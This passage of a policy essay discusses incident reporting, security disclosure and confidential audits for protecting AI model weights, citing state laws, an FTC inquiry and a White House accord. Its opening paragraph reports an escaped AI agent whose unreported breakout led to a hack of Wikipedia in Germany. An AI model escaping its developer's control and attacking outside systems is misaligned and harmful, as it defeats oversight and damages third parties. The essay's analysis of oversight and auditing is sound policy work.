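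Escaped agents have caused at least one other dispute about reporting. According to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026), a breakout in spring 2026 that OpenAI hadn't reported led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany. OpenAI responded in September that it was reviewing how it reports such cases, would share a framework within weeks, and was working with dozens of government agencies.

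California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, about 1% of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. A developer that breaks the rule would probably suffer more from the embarrassment than from the fine.

A duty to report incidents also applies only after the damage is done, and only if the company notices. Illinois' SB 315 addresses this by requiring audits. An auditor can find a forgotten copy of the weights before a thief does. But the requirement doesn't start until 2028, which is a long wait in a field where models change every few months.

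### Official inquiries and the White House accord

The European Commission asked developers for information about their security in August 2026, the month its power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect. Unlike the OECD with its questionnaire, the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request under the Act. The company can also share details in confidence that it would not put on a public website.

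On 30 September, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that there was an industry-wide inquiry. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. American law already forbids companies to deceive customers, so a false statement about security could lead to legal action even in a state with no AI law. Lawyers therefore have reason to make public claims both accurate and vague.

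The day before, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the promises in court. The external auditor could be the most valuable part, but its value depends on what the auditor may see and whether the company can replace one who reaches an unwelcome conclusion.

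### How much to disclose

Developers have good reason to keep some security details private. If a company reveals that its software raises an alarm when somebody opens 300 files in a day, a thief can avoid detection by opening fewer. An intelligence service can use a list of suppliers to decide which ones to infiltrate, and attackers can use a description of an unfixed flaw to exploit it.

Cryptographers have long designed systems to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about them except the key, because attackers usually find out how a system works anyway. The same reasoning applies to many protections for model weights. A thief gains little from learning that two people must approve each decryption, since he still has to corrupt or deceive both of them. A physical cap on the rate of outgoing data works just as well if the rate is public. The reasoning applies less well to alarm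 thresholds and staff monitoring, which work partly by surprise.

A developer could therefore publish a lot at little risk. It could name the class of attacker it plans to stop, as Google DeepMind did, and give the rough number of people who can read its weights. It could state whether it caps outgoing data, when outsiders last tried to steal a dummy model, and whether they succeeded. It could publish most flaws after fixing them, as OpenAI did with some of the flaws its agents had found. Customers and governments would learn a great deal from these disclosures, which would give a capable state little that it couldn't get by other means.

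Companies can also use secrecy to hide weak security. An outsider can't tell this motive from a legitimate one, because well-protected and badly protected companies can decline to answer in the same words. SB 53 handles this problem fairly well. It lets a developer remove details from its published framework to protect trade secrets or security, but the developer must describe the kind of information it removed, justify the removal as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

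Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration declined to publish its AI security framework, and that prominent organisations on the left and right asked for its release. If the administration holds companies to an unpublished standard, outsiders can't judge what passing it means.

### What a confidential audit would need

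In a confidential audit, an outsider inspects everything and publishes only a conclusion. Financial auditors have long worked this way. Investors don't see a company's invoices, but they know an independent auditor has looked at a sample.

The auditors would need a standard to audit against. RAND never intended its benchmarks as a compliance regime, and the SL5 draft covers only part of what SL5 requires, so somebody would first have to turn them into questions with clear answers. An auditor can determine whether fewer than 50 people can read the weights, for example, but not whether access is "appropriately limited."

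Auditors would also need to test security themselves, because documents only describe what is supposed to happen. They could check what actually happens by reading access logs, interviewing staff and making a surprise attempt to remove a dummy file. METR and Redwood Research's work at OpenAI is the closest recent example, but OpenAI decided which dates counted as part of the incident, and the reviewers hadn't verified its later fixes when they reported. An auditor should therefore be able to widen the scope of a review and return to check fixes.

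Auditing RAND's 38 attack vectors across five environments would mean checking 190 combinations. If each took two auditors two days (an invented figure), the audit would take 760 auditor-days, or about four and a half months for a team of eight. By then, on AISI's measure, models would be able to complete hacking tasks almost twice as long. A company would do better to have auditors on site all year, checking a few vectors at a time, than to prepare for one large inspection.

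Few people know both how a training cluster works and how an intelligence service recruits spies, and most of them already work for developers or governments. Auditors might also need security clearances, because they can't judge defences against a state without knowing what that state has done elsewhere.

An auditor whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could assign auditors and collect the fee from the company, or companies could be required to explain publicly why they want to change auditors before doing so. Either would be better than leaving the choice entirely to managers whose work the auditor judges.

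The best argument against confidential audits is that they create a new target. A firm that audits five developers would hold a list of the weaknesses of all five, and would probably be easier to break into than any of them. It could reduce this danger by working only on each developer's premises and machines, taking away only its conclusions, and using separate teams for competing companies. Its staff would need the same vetting as the developers' engineers, which would make good auditors even harder to find.

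The published conclusion could be short. It might state that ten testers with $1 million and three months failed to steal a dummy model, that the audit left out two of the company's data centres, and that one serious weakness hasn't been fixed. A customer could learn more from those facts than from any of the 2025 Hiroshima answers, and a thief still wouldn't know where the weakness was.
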